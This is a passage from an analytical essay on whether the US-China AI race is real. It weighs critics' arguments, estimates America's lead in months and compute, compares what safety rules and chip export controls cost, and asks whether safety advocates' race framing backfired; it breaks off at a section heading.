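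China's priorities may also reflect its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, their aims could change once they had more chips, and a supporter of export controls could argue that the controls are working.

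The argument also works only against people who think winning means reaching AGI first. For those who measure the lead by market share, as David Sacks does, the AI+ plan makes China a more serious competitor, because the plan's purpose is widespread use.

### No finish line

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that competition in AI has no clear end, an objection that would hold even if China wanted AGI as badly as OpenAI does. The space race ended when an American planted a flag on the Moon, but in AI both countries will keep building better systems, and each will soon have whatever the other invents. The two law professors argue that a leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They think anyone who means this by "winning" should say so.

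Even very advanced AI might not let one country dominate its rivals. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent from a superintelligent attacker. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge spreads to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which does much more computation on a problem before answering. Researchers had long speculated that this would give models new abilities, but they didn't know whether it would work on a large scale. Although OpenAI kept its methods secret, competitors learned from the release that the approach worked and could now put their effort into it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.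 The breakthrough also moved the contest from chips, where America was well ahead, towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could come up with their own ideas.

AI advances also leak to competitors in many ways besides distillation through fake accounts. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built small versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly assembled teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

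Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds up the competitor instead of leaving it behind. This is probably right, but it doesn't show that speed is useless. Suppose a Chinese company always takes four months to copy an American breakthrough. If the American company doubles its pace, the Chinese company's models will also improve twice as fast and still be four months behind, so China will get any dangerous capabilities sooner. But if only the American company slows down, it could lose some of its four-month lead, because Chinese developers can also discover things on their own.

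Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft, and in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing know-how that is hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. Arbel and Tokson think a lasting lead in the AI business is also unlikely, since customers can switch models when another is cheaper or more convenient.

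### If AI can improve AI

Much of this would change if AI systems took over AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects, because even a small lead might then keep growing. In their survey of expert opinion, Amadori and colleagues quote an old Anthropic pitch to investors predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. At the end of 2026 several companies are still close together, but the prediction was about the years that follow.

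How much a four-month lag matters depends on the speed of progress. If AI systems doubled in some useful ability every year, a company four months behind would have about 80 per cent of the leader's ability. If they doubled every month, it would have a sixteenth. A company that copied a breakthrough in four months would be doing well at the slower pace, but might have no hope of catching up at the faster one.

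Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would keep accelerating. So far, each equal gain from scaling has required multiplying the compute, and they expect chips, factories and electricity to become the limits. China may have an advantage in some of these, particularly electricity. They overstate that advantage when they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has; it added about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of the American total. They think rivals would soon catch up once the rivals' own systems began to improve themselves. That would happen only if the leader had slowed down by then, which is the point in dispute. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, think the early stages of self-improvement are arguably already visible in how much AI coding agents contribute to AI engineering.

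So the leak argument works well against people who think of AI as an ordinary industry, but much less so against Amodei or Aschenbrenner. But those two also need Americans to be able to control the system that provides a decisive lead, because otherwise the lead wouldn't help America. Arbel and Tokson call it "collective suicide with extra steps" to build superintelligence before anyone can make it safe.

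A lead could also matter without being decisive. *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on LessWrong, considers the worry that steady economic, military and industrial gains for the Chinese Communist Party would make the world more authoritarian. It notes that people who expect such gradual gains may see even more reason to race. The essay criticizes this argument as sloppy and says that anyone who accepts it should regard racing as deeply regrettable and look for ways to get out of the race through coordination.

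The worry is reasonable, and Arbel and Tokson partly share it. They think an American lead is valuable, but only in the way that a lead in any other important industry is valuable, and that governments should weigh it against safety as they do with medicines, chemicals and cars. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

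### What fewer rules would buy

Abiri asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure, leaving aside whether the race is real. Abiri criticizes the belief that each month of extra speed helps national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight would, and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". This belief holds only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty releases take away.

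Abiri cites benchmarks as evidence against a lasting American lead. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. America had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity as China throughout. The real change was somewhat smaller than these numbers, because once the best models answer nearly everything on a test correctly, the gap has to shrink even if one of them is much better at harder work.

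Abiri argues that rules needn't slow companies down, relying mostly on examples from other industries. The typical American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent. But these examples compare better regulation with worse, and Abiri's opponents want very little regulation of any kind. Abiri also admits that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The examples support the more modest conclusion that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one.

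Abiri's argument about China is better supported. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required security assessments before release. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while it waited for approval, an example Abiri takes from Ó hÉigeartaigh. Yet when R1 came out, David Sacks said Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

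Baidu's six-month delay also weakens Abiri's own case, because it was longer than the four months between o1 and R1. A similar delay could erase an American company's whole lead. According to Abiri, most later Chinese models were approved in weeks, once the paperwork was standardised. A safety law that requires approval before release would need a similarly fast process.

Abiri is most persuasive on whether being first brings security. If capabilities spread within months, a model that an American company releases without safeguards will soon help America's enemies too. Beating China also would not stop a terrorist from using an American model to help make a biological weapon. Abiri is less convincing about AGI, where part of the support comes from *AI 2027*, an imagined future in which China steals an American model and both countries rush ahead. The scenario can show how things might go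 wrong, but it isn't evidence of how likely that is.

### Who benefits from the story

The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that the technology industry and its national security allies used talk of a race both to resist regulation and to win public money. It also described how the talk had become institutional. When the NSCAI closed in October 2021, Eric Schmidt founded a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with the same leadership and much the same goals. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute, had earlier called the industry's warnings about China "a really convenient narrative", in a remark reproduced in the institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*. She said it implied that stopping to think about ethics would get in the way of winning. The institute added in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that such stories make AI's current direction look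 inevitable.

In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Officials could check this claim, and one later concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.

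A claim can be both convenient and true. The companies' interests also conflict, since Anthropic uses the race to argue for the chip limits that Nvidia opposes. Self-interest helps explain which policy each company attaches to the race, but it isn't evidence about whether the race exists. Critics have made the same charge against safety advocates who spread the framing, but the advocates' motives don't settle that question either.

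Still, the criticism helps outsiders decide how much evidence to ask for. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI companies to earlier groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition that exaggerated foreign threats. Outsiders can count chips and read Chinese plans for themselves, but they should be more suspicious of a company's account of secret Chinese projects, especially when it comes with a request for money.

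### Talking a race into existence

The idea that talk of an AI race might itself be dangerous predates ChatGPT. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. They thought both might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely.

International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one country takes a step it considers defensive, its rival sees preparation for an attack and responds, and both end up less safe. Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor can start this cycle, because Beijing sees each new American investment as proof that the race is on, and Washington sees Chinese investment the same way.

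Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing to superintelligence yet, but they fear that America could provoke it into starting. America might then lose the race. It might also end up in a war, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to strike before that happens. They think an attack on a nuclear power is hard to imagine while its AI programme looks harmless, but would be less so if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious flashpoint.

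They worry most that humans could lose control of AI altogether. Building it safely takes longer than building it carelessly, so a race encourages carelessness. They quote a 2025 paper's warning that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Two of that paper's three writers, Schmidt and Wang, had done as much as almost anyone to persuade Washington that it was in a race.

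There is little direct evidence that American talk of a race has changed Chinese policy. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures. This is only one remark, but it describes a plausible way the framing could do harm. The framing hasn't ruled out diplomacy, since the two governments were reportedly considering official discussions about AI by May 2026.

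*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that supporters of racing usually answer that China would race whatever America did. China's 2017 plan gives them some support, because it came before most of the American alarm, but its goal for 2030 fell short of racing to build superintelligence.

The critics' own arguments raise a bigger difficulty. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China still hasn't joined a race to AGI after years of American race talk and chip controls. If so, the talk can't be very effective at starting one. Rendall and colleagues could reply that Beijing may react late, once it believes Washington is serious about reaching superintelligence first. The line about general AI in the 2026 plan might be an early sign of that, or it might equally be a response to how much the technology had improved.

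Scholars disagree about whether developing AI faster is destabilising. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argued that faster development of AGI could make relations between great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues expect the opposite, partly because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could badly misjudge the other's strength.

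They also want countries to share methods for keeping AI under control, as America told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so this would be worth doing even if China is already racing.

### The critics and chip controls

Paul Triolo rejects the chip controls outright. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he argues that they have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked China into restricting critical minerals, and spurred on Huawei. He also thinks they have blocked cooperation on safety, which can't work without China. He worries that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI with Taiwanese chips. He would start by talking to China about AGI and relaxing some controls, such as those on chips for running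 finished models, to build trust.

Abiri also doubts that the controls can preserve a lead, but is less categorical and doesn't call for their repeal. Abiri cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that the controls had hindered innovation at the firms affected, and infers that they may have strengthened the competition. That inference depends on how many of the thirty were Chinese, which Abiri doesn't say. If most were American and allied companies, the study would help supporters of the controls by countering their opponents' claim that lost sales hurt American research.

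The other critics' arguments are more compatible with export controls. The AI Now Institute's complaint is mainly about rules and subsidies at home. Rendall and colleagues don't say whether America should sell China chips. Arbel and Tokson don't discuss export controls either, but they say policymakers may be right to seek a lasting lead through chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity. If ideas spread within months and chip factories take many years to match, hardware is the one part of AI where America could stay ahead for long. Someone who accepts their account of how knowledge spreads therefore has a reason to keep the controls that Triolo wants to loosen.

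## How much each policy would change the lead

Few people who cite America's lead over China to argue for a policy say how many months the policy would add to or take from that lead. Anthropic is an exception. It predicted a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls. Rough estimates are possible for most other policies too, starting from how far ahead American models are now and how much more compute America has.

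### How far ahead American models are

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the American frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag measured this way therefore depends partly on who released a model most recently.

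American government evaluators found a much bigger gap in the spring. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reported that the model, the most capable Chinese one CAISI had tested by then, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models released two months before.

CAISI scored the models with a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI reports, every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

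CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which reduces the risk that American officials favoured American models. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 solved 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent.

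*How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and can tune a model for well-known kinds of test. Both practices would make any model look better than it is, but they are most useful to a developer trying to show that it has caught up.

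Old tests also hide differences between models. On one set of benchmarks, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, gave DeepSeek's V3 a score of 94.1 in December 2024 and GPT-4o 95.5. But OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 three months earlier, so DeepSeek had caught up with a model that was no longer at the frontier. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart (Caixin Global, 2026), but that gap can't be converted into months without knowing how hard the remaining questions are.

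The gap varies by subject as well. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the best open model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. That July, British and American government testers examined an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

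Two indexes from the same testing company can give different results. On another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of every other American model listed in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). That index is useful for comparing new releases, but its tests change between versions. Raschka used the company's Progress Index because it keeps a common scale over time.

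Some of the measurements also compare different groups of models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, both open and closed, trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Its later figure of four months, for the first part of 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones. Chinese and open-weight models overlap heavily, since the best open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed. None of these figures includes unreleased models, so the lead inside the laboratories could be longer or shorter.

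A reasonable range for America's lead at the end of 2026 is three to eight months. The low end comes from public tests of the newest model, and the high end comes from CAISI's broader tests, which are harder to prepare for but several months older.

### How much more compute America has

The difference in compute is much larger, at about 7 to 1. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

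Counting by owner gives a different answer. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent. That would be a ratio of about 14 to 1, but the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by then, about a third of all the compute in the country. Including those chips lowers the ratio to roughly 10 to 1.

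Smuggling is hard to measure, and Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated their figures for China as lower bounds because the figures included only verified systems.

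The trend favours America for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chip output, as a share of Nvidia's, to fall from just under 4 per cent in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What safety rules cost

People argued that America's lead was big enough to allow for regulation before anyone had estimated how much regulation would reduce it. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* made this argument in 2023, partly on the grounds that chip controls would keep China from training the next generation of models. It predicted that audits and reporting rules would have a minimal effect on the pace of research but gave no figure.

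In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander considered how California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Dean Ball would affect America's lead. All three would mainly require the biggest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, and report any that could to the government.

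Alexander thought testing would be the main expense. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar tests, and he guessed their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the work itself, because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's next big model, GPT-6, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would cost about a thousandth of that or less.

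People who worked at AI companies told Alexander this estimate was too low. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and a way to check where chips are, which safety advocates were likely to ask for next. If America could train a model ten times as big as China's best without these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as big with them.

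These are informal guesses, and the 1 per cent figure comes from people he doesn't name. But a new rule also adds less burden when companies already do much of what it requires. The big developers were testing their models before any of these laws existed, and OpenAI said the European code it had agreed to sign overlapped with much of what California was considering.

Alexander compared his 2 per cent with the effects of chip policy. He used projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much. If Washington let Nvidia sell China the advanced chips then under discussion, America would add only about 1.7 times as much, and in one scenario with aggressive exports, China would add more than America.

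He thought it was inconsistent to support those sales while opposing safety rules for the sake of the race, and he named David Sacks as someone who did both. This criticism is weaker against Sacks, who measures the lead by market share, than against anyone who thinks the lead means having the most capable models.

### Turning compute into months

Alexander put the value of a tenfold compute advantage at one to two years. A simple formula uses that figure to compare policies. It is only an illustration:

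lead = T × log10(US compute ÷ Chinese compute) − d

T is the lead, in months, that a tenfold compute advantage gives, and d is any delay a policy causes. The logarithm reflects the scaling laws behind Amodei's argument for chip controls, in which each further improvement of the same size takes ten times as much compute. At 10 to 1, the logarithm is 1, so the lead is T minus d.

With T at 12 to 24 months, the formula predicts a lead of one to two years, but the measured gap is three to eight months. Chinese developers may be making up part of the difference through distillation, published research and rented chips, or Alexander may have overestimated how much compute adds to the lead. The last column of the table therefore sets T at three to eight months, so that a ratio of 10 to 1 gives the measured lead.

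| Change | Lead lost if T is 12–24 months | Lead lost if T is 3–8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2 per cent to training costs | 3–6 days | 1–2 days |
| Rules or licences add 10 per cent | 15–30 days | 4–10 days |
| Every release comes four weeks later | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Smuggling cuts the ratio from 31:1 to 10:1 | 6–12 months | 1.5–4 months |
| Chip sales cut the ratio from 10:1 to 1.7:1 | 9–18 months | 2–6 months |

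On either assumption, the chip sales in the last row shorten the lead by at least 80 times as much as Alexander's 2 per cent. Even if the burden of safety rules were five times his estimate, they would shorten the lead by no more than a month. He concedes that ten burdens of 10 per cent each might change the outcome of a close race. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a combined loss of five to ten months with T at 12 to 24.

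The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the other demands. If the state laws on frontier models add 1 per cent to training costs, overriding them would gain America about three days at most, and nothing if Congress put the same duties into federal law. Licensing a million books at HarperCollins's price would cost $5 billion, a tenth of a $50 billion training run, so it belongs in the second row. (That leaves out the harder problem of text whose owners nobody can find.)

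The figures for chip sales are probably too high for the first year, because the Institute for Progress compared only the compute each country would add and left out America's large existing stock. If America starts with ten times as much compute as China and doubles its stock in a year, while China adds 1 unit for every 1.7 that America adds, America's overall advantage falls to about 2.9 to 1. That would shorten the lead by 6 to 13 months if T is 12 to 24 months. The lead would shrink by the full amount only if the sales continued.

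H200 sales to China barely started in 2026 because Beijing restricted purchases, so the table shows the potential effect of the decision to sell, not what happened.

A bigger problem with the formula is that compute determines a model's quality much less neatly than the formula implies. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as OpenAI used to train GPT-5, released a month later. GPT-5 still scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. If developers differ that much in how well they use their chips, anything that slows a company's researchers or drives them away could matter more than a small rise in costs.

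### Time, staff and later rules

Rohit Krishnan argued roughly this in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agreed with most of Alexander's individual points but thought you couldn't add up the cost of testers and treat the rest of the company as unaffected. He argued that compliance makes people coordinate more, which slows the cycle of trying something and improving it. His example was Facebook's legal department, which had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but, he said, strained the business by far more than 2.5 per cent.

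The example is plausible, but Krishnan doesn't measure the strain, and he admits that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth it. Alexander also meant his 1 per cent to include complexity, staff and delay. Still, Krishnan is right that a percentage of training costs is a poor way to express lost time. According to the formula, delaying every release by four weeks does as much harm as raising training costs by 9 to 19 per cent, even with T at 12 to 24 months. If the true lead is only three months, four weeks is almost a third of it.

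The laws Alexander examined would not necessarily cause a delay like that, because companies can write safety policies and run most tests while they are still developing a model. A law that makes developers wait for a government decision could cause one, unless it lets them go ahead after a deadline, as OpenAI proposed in 2026.

If a company's scientists can use a finished model while the government tests it, delaying its release needn't delay their next model. Chinese companies that learn by distillation would also have to wait for the release. A four-week delay would therefore lose the company four weeks of sales but might shorten America's lead in capability by much less than four weeks.

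Slower research is worse because the losses accumulate. If compliance slowed American research by 2 per cent, America would lose about a week of its lead every year. Aschenbrenner was willing to accept a 10 per cent slowdown in exchange for better security. That would shorten the lead by about five weeks a year. Assuming a theft would wipe out the entire lead, security that strict would be worthwhile with a three-month lead only if it reduced the annual chance of theft by at least 40 percentage points. With an eight-month lead, 15 points would be enough. A security rule that slowed research much less would need only a much smaller reduction.

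Alexander thinks some safety rules could lengthen the lead for this reason. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights, and tracking chips' locations would make smuggling harder. Krishnan replied that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress didn't seem to depend on stealing them. American agencies have since called distillation central to Chinese companies' strategy, but protecting the weights doesn't stop it. Chip tracking is the stronger example, since smuggling accounts for about a third of China's compute.

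Krishnan also worried about recruitment, because he doubted that the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire would be keen on more compliance. A reader answered that most of the strong researchers they knew wanted to build AGI with some care, and that many had ended up at Anthropic. Both claims are only impressions, though Anthropic's success makes it hard to believe that an interest in safety drives away talent.

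His last objection was that rules tend to grow. He pointed to finance after 2008 and aviation after the attacks of September 2001, where sensible precautions created an apparatus that kept expanding. Alexander drew the opposite lesson from aviation. He argued that governments overreact after disasters, so a modest rule that halves the chance of one might save the industry from much harsher rules. Both accounts fit the history, and which one applies to AI depends on whether modest rules prevent accidents.

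The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Krishnan wrote that most of the rules then proposed didn't yet seem to threaten America's position, and that chip embargoes were probably good even though they help Huawei. He mainly wanted people to argue about particular rules and say what kind of future they expected. Every month could matter if AI rapidly improves itself, but rules on developers would reduce America's lead very little if progress is slower and the country keeps its tenfold advantage in compute.

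### Rules for people who use AI

Alexander's one large concession was that laws such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act might discourage small organizations from using AI. As passed, the act required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make important decisions to assess the system for discrimination every year, tell the people affected, and let them appeal. A small clinic might do without AI to avoid the paperwork, whereas a trillion-dollar developer can absorb a fixed cost for each training run.

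Extra compute doesn't make up for that, and the formula can't measure it. Alexander thought China expected to be one or two years behind in models and hoped to win by putting them into factories, drones and schools faster than America could. If so, a burdensome law on users could hurt America more than a much stricter law on the few companies that train frontier models. The law on users would also matter more to people who think AI will change the world gradually, because they have less reason to care who has the best model in a given month.

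America has a large lead in AI revenue. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue is a poor measure of how widely people use each country's AI, because many of the best Chinese models are free to download.

### Did the chip controls help China?

The table is based on the assumption that losing chips would change nothing else about Chinese developers. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, which draws on policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

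One measure was forking, which means copying a project to work on one's own version. Around major American policy events, Chinese-associated projects on language models gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week each, and American ones gained 0.012. The difference was greatest around export controls on advanced compute. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted, relative to American researchers, towards subjects such as compressing models and running them more cheaply.

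This shows that the shift coincided with the controls, but it doesn't prove that the controls caused it. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls and would have drawn Chinese developers to language models anyway. Chinese policy had also favoured open-source software for years. Comparing Chinese projects with American ones helps, because both experienced the same excitement about AI, but China had more catching up to do. The effect was also small in absolute terms, at about one extra fork per project every seven weeks, and a fork indicates interest in a model, but not that anyone improved it.

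Alexander rejected the idea that chip shortages had made Chinese developers more efficient. He said researchers in both countries were already working as hard as they could to improve efficiency, and that Chinese models got no more out of their compute than American ones. When he asked people who made this argument whether America should adopt safety rules a hundred times stricter, so that its own developers would benefit from having fewer chips, they didn't think it should.

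Some of the data are less favourable to him. Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model in July 2025, and OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, eleven days later. Epoch AI estimates that both took nearly the same compute to train, and Qwen3 scored 145 on Epoch's index to gpt-oss-120b's 140. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI wasn't releasing its best work and distillation may have helped Alibaba. NIST also found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a similarly capable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

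But a modest gain in efficiency wouldn't make the controls self-defeating. To cancel the difference between 10 to 1 and 1.7 to 1, the shortage of chips would have to make Chinese developers about six times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, while American developers gained nothing. American developers would be especially unlikely to gain nothing, because Chinese developers publish so much of their work.

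The controls may have done more to increase the use of Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in both countries used Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, though American patents hardly mentioned them. If chip shortages pushed Chinese companies towards giving their models away, America may have kept more of its lead in capability but lost some of its lead in users.

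## Whether safety advocates' race framing backfired

Some of the people who designed or defended the chip controls were worried mainly about catastrophic risks from AI. They told officials that America had to stay ahead of China, and the government restricted chip exports. Other safety advocates think that argument was a mistake, because it taught politicians to fear losing a race and so gave them a reason to reject safety rules.

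The race framing backfired if advocates' use of it made the rules they wanted less likely, or racing more likely. Showing that rules failed or that America is racing isn't enough, since both might have happened anyway. The framing could have backfired only on advocates who never wanted a race. Aschenbrenner, as Transformer points out, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, so if he helped start a race, his argument did what he intended.

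### Who used it and who refused

Jason Matheny is the clearest early case, because he studied existential risk at Oxford before helping prepare the 2022 chip controls. Transformer also names Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on technology. Their backgrounds were in national security and cybersecurity, so it is debatable whether they count as safety advocates. Amodei and Aschenbrenner then argued publicly that a lead would allow more time for safety.

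The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* is harder to classify. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They described AI as a contest between great powers and wanted America to make more of its own chips. But they opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would see it coming and might sabotage it. They expected the threat of sabotage to restrain both countries, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. An official who followed their advice would try to keep up with China but not to win outright. That is very different from the "AI War" in Wang's newspaper advertisement that January.

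Max Tegmark rejected the framing altogether. In his reply to Amodei, *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued that an American race to AGI "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. He called it a "suicide race" because researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so unlike in an ordinary arms race, both countries would lose as soon as either one built it.

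Tegmark wanted governments to approve AI as they approve medicines. Companies could freely sell "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific goals, once it met national safety standards. They couldn't deploy AGI, or do the riskiest development, until they had shown with numbers that it was safe. Tegmark thought America and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for aircraft and drugs, and would then have a reason to impose them on everyone else. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a country that bans a badly tested drug gives up little to its rivals, but a country that delays AGI might give up a great deal if its rival is less cautious or less worried.

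As one reader commented on the essay, the two sides' underlying disagreement is whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. If losing control would be five times as bad as Chinese dominance, racing is worthwhile only when it cuts the chance of Chinese dominance by more than five percentage points for every point it adds to the chance of losing control. Tegmark thinks the added risk is enormous. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could escape human control, but they expect to prevent it.

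The campaign group PauseAI also rejects racing. On its website, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, it calls primarily for an international pause "enforced by a treaty" that China would also have to sign, rather than asking America to stop alone.

By 2025 the disagreement had split the AI safety movement. Tegmark described one camp that wanted to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thought somebody would build it anyway, and another that didn't want to race at all. A writer who shared his post on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, concluded "with dismay" that most of the effective altruism movement, and most of its money and influence, was in the first camp. That is one person's impression, but effective altruism's largest donor had paid for much of the policy work on China.

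Advocates had been warned about race rhetoric since 2018, when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described its dangers and Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions between China and the United States. In November 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely accused China hawks of "manufacturing" an arms race. A few weeks later *The Compendium*, a long statement of the case that AI could cause human extinction, also criticised the race narrative. Rendall and colleagues cite both Lovely and *The Compendium*, along with Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that people associated with the United States had constructed the narrative almost entirely by themselves.

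### The case that it backfired

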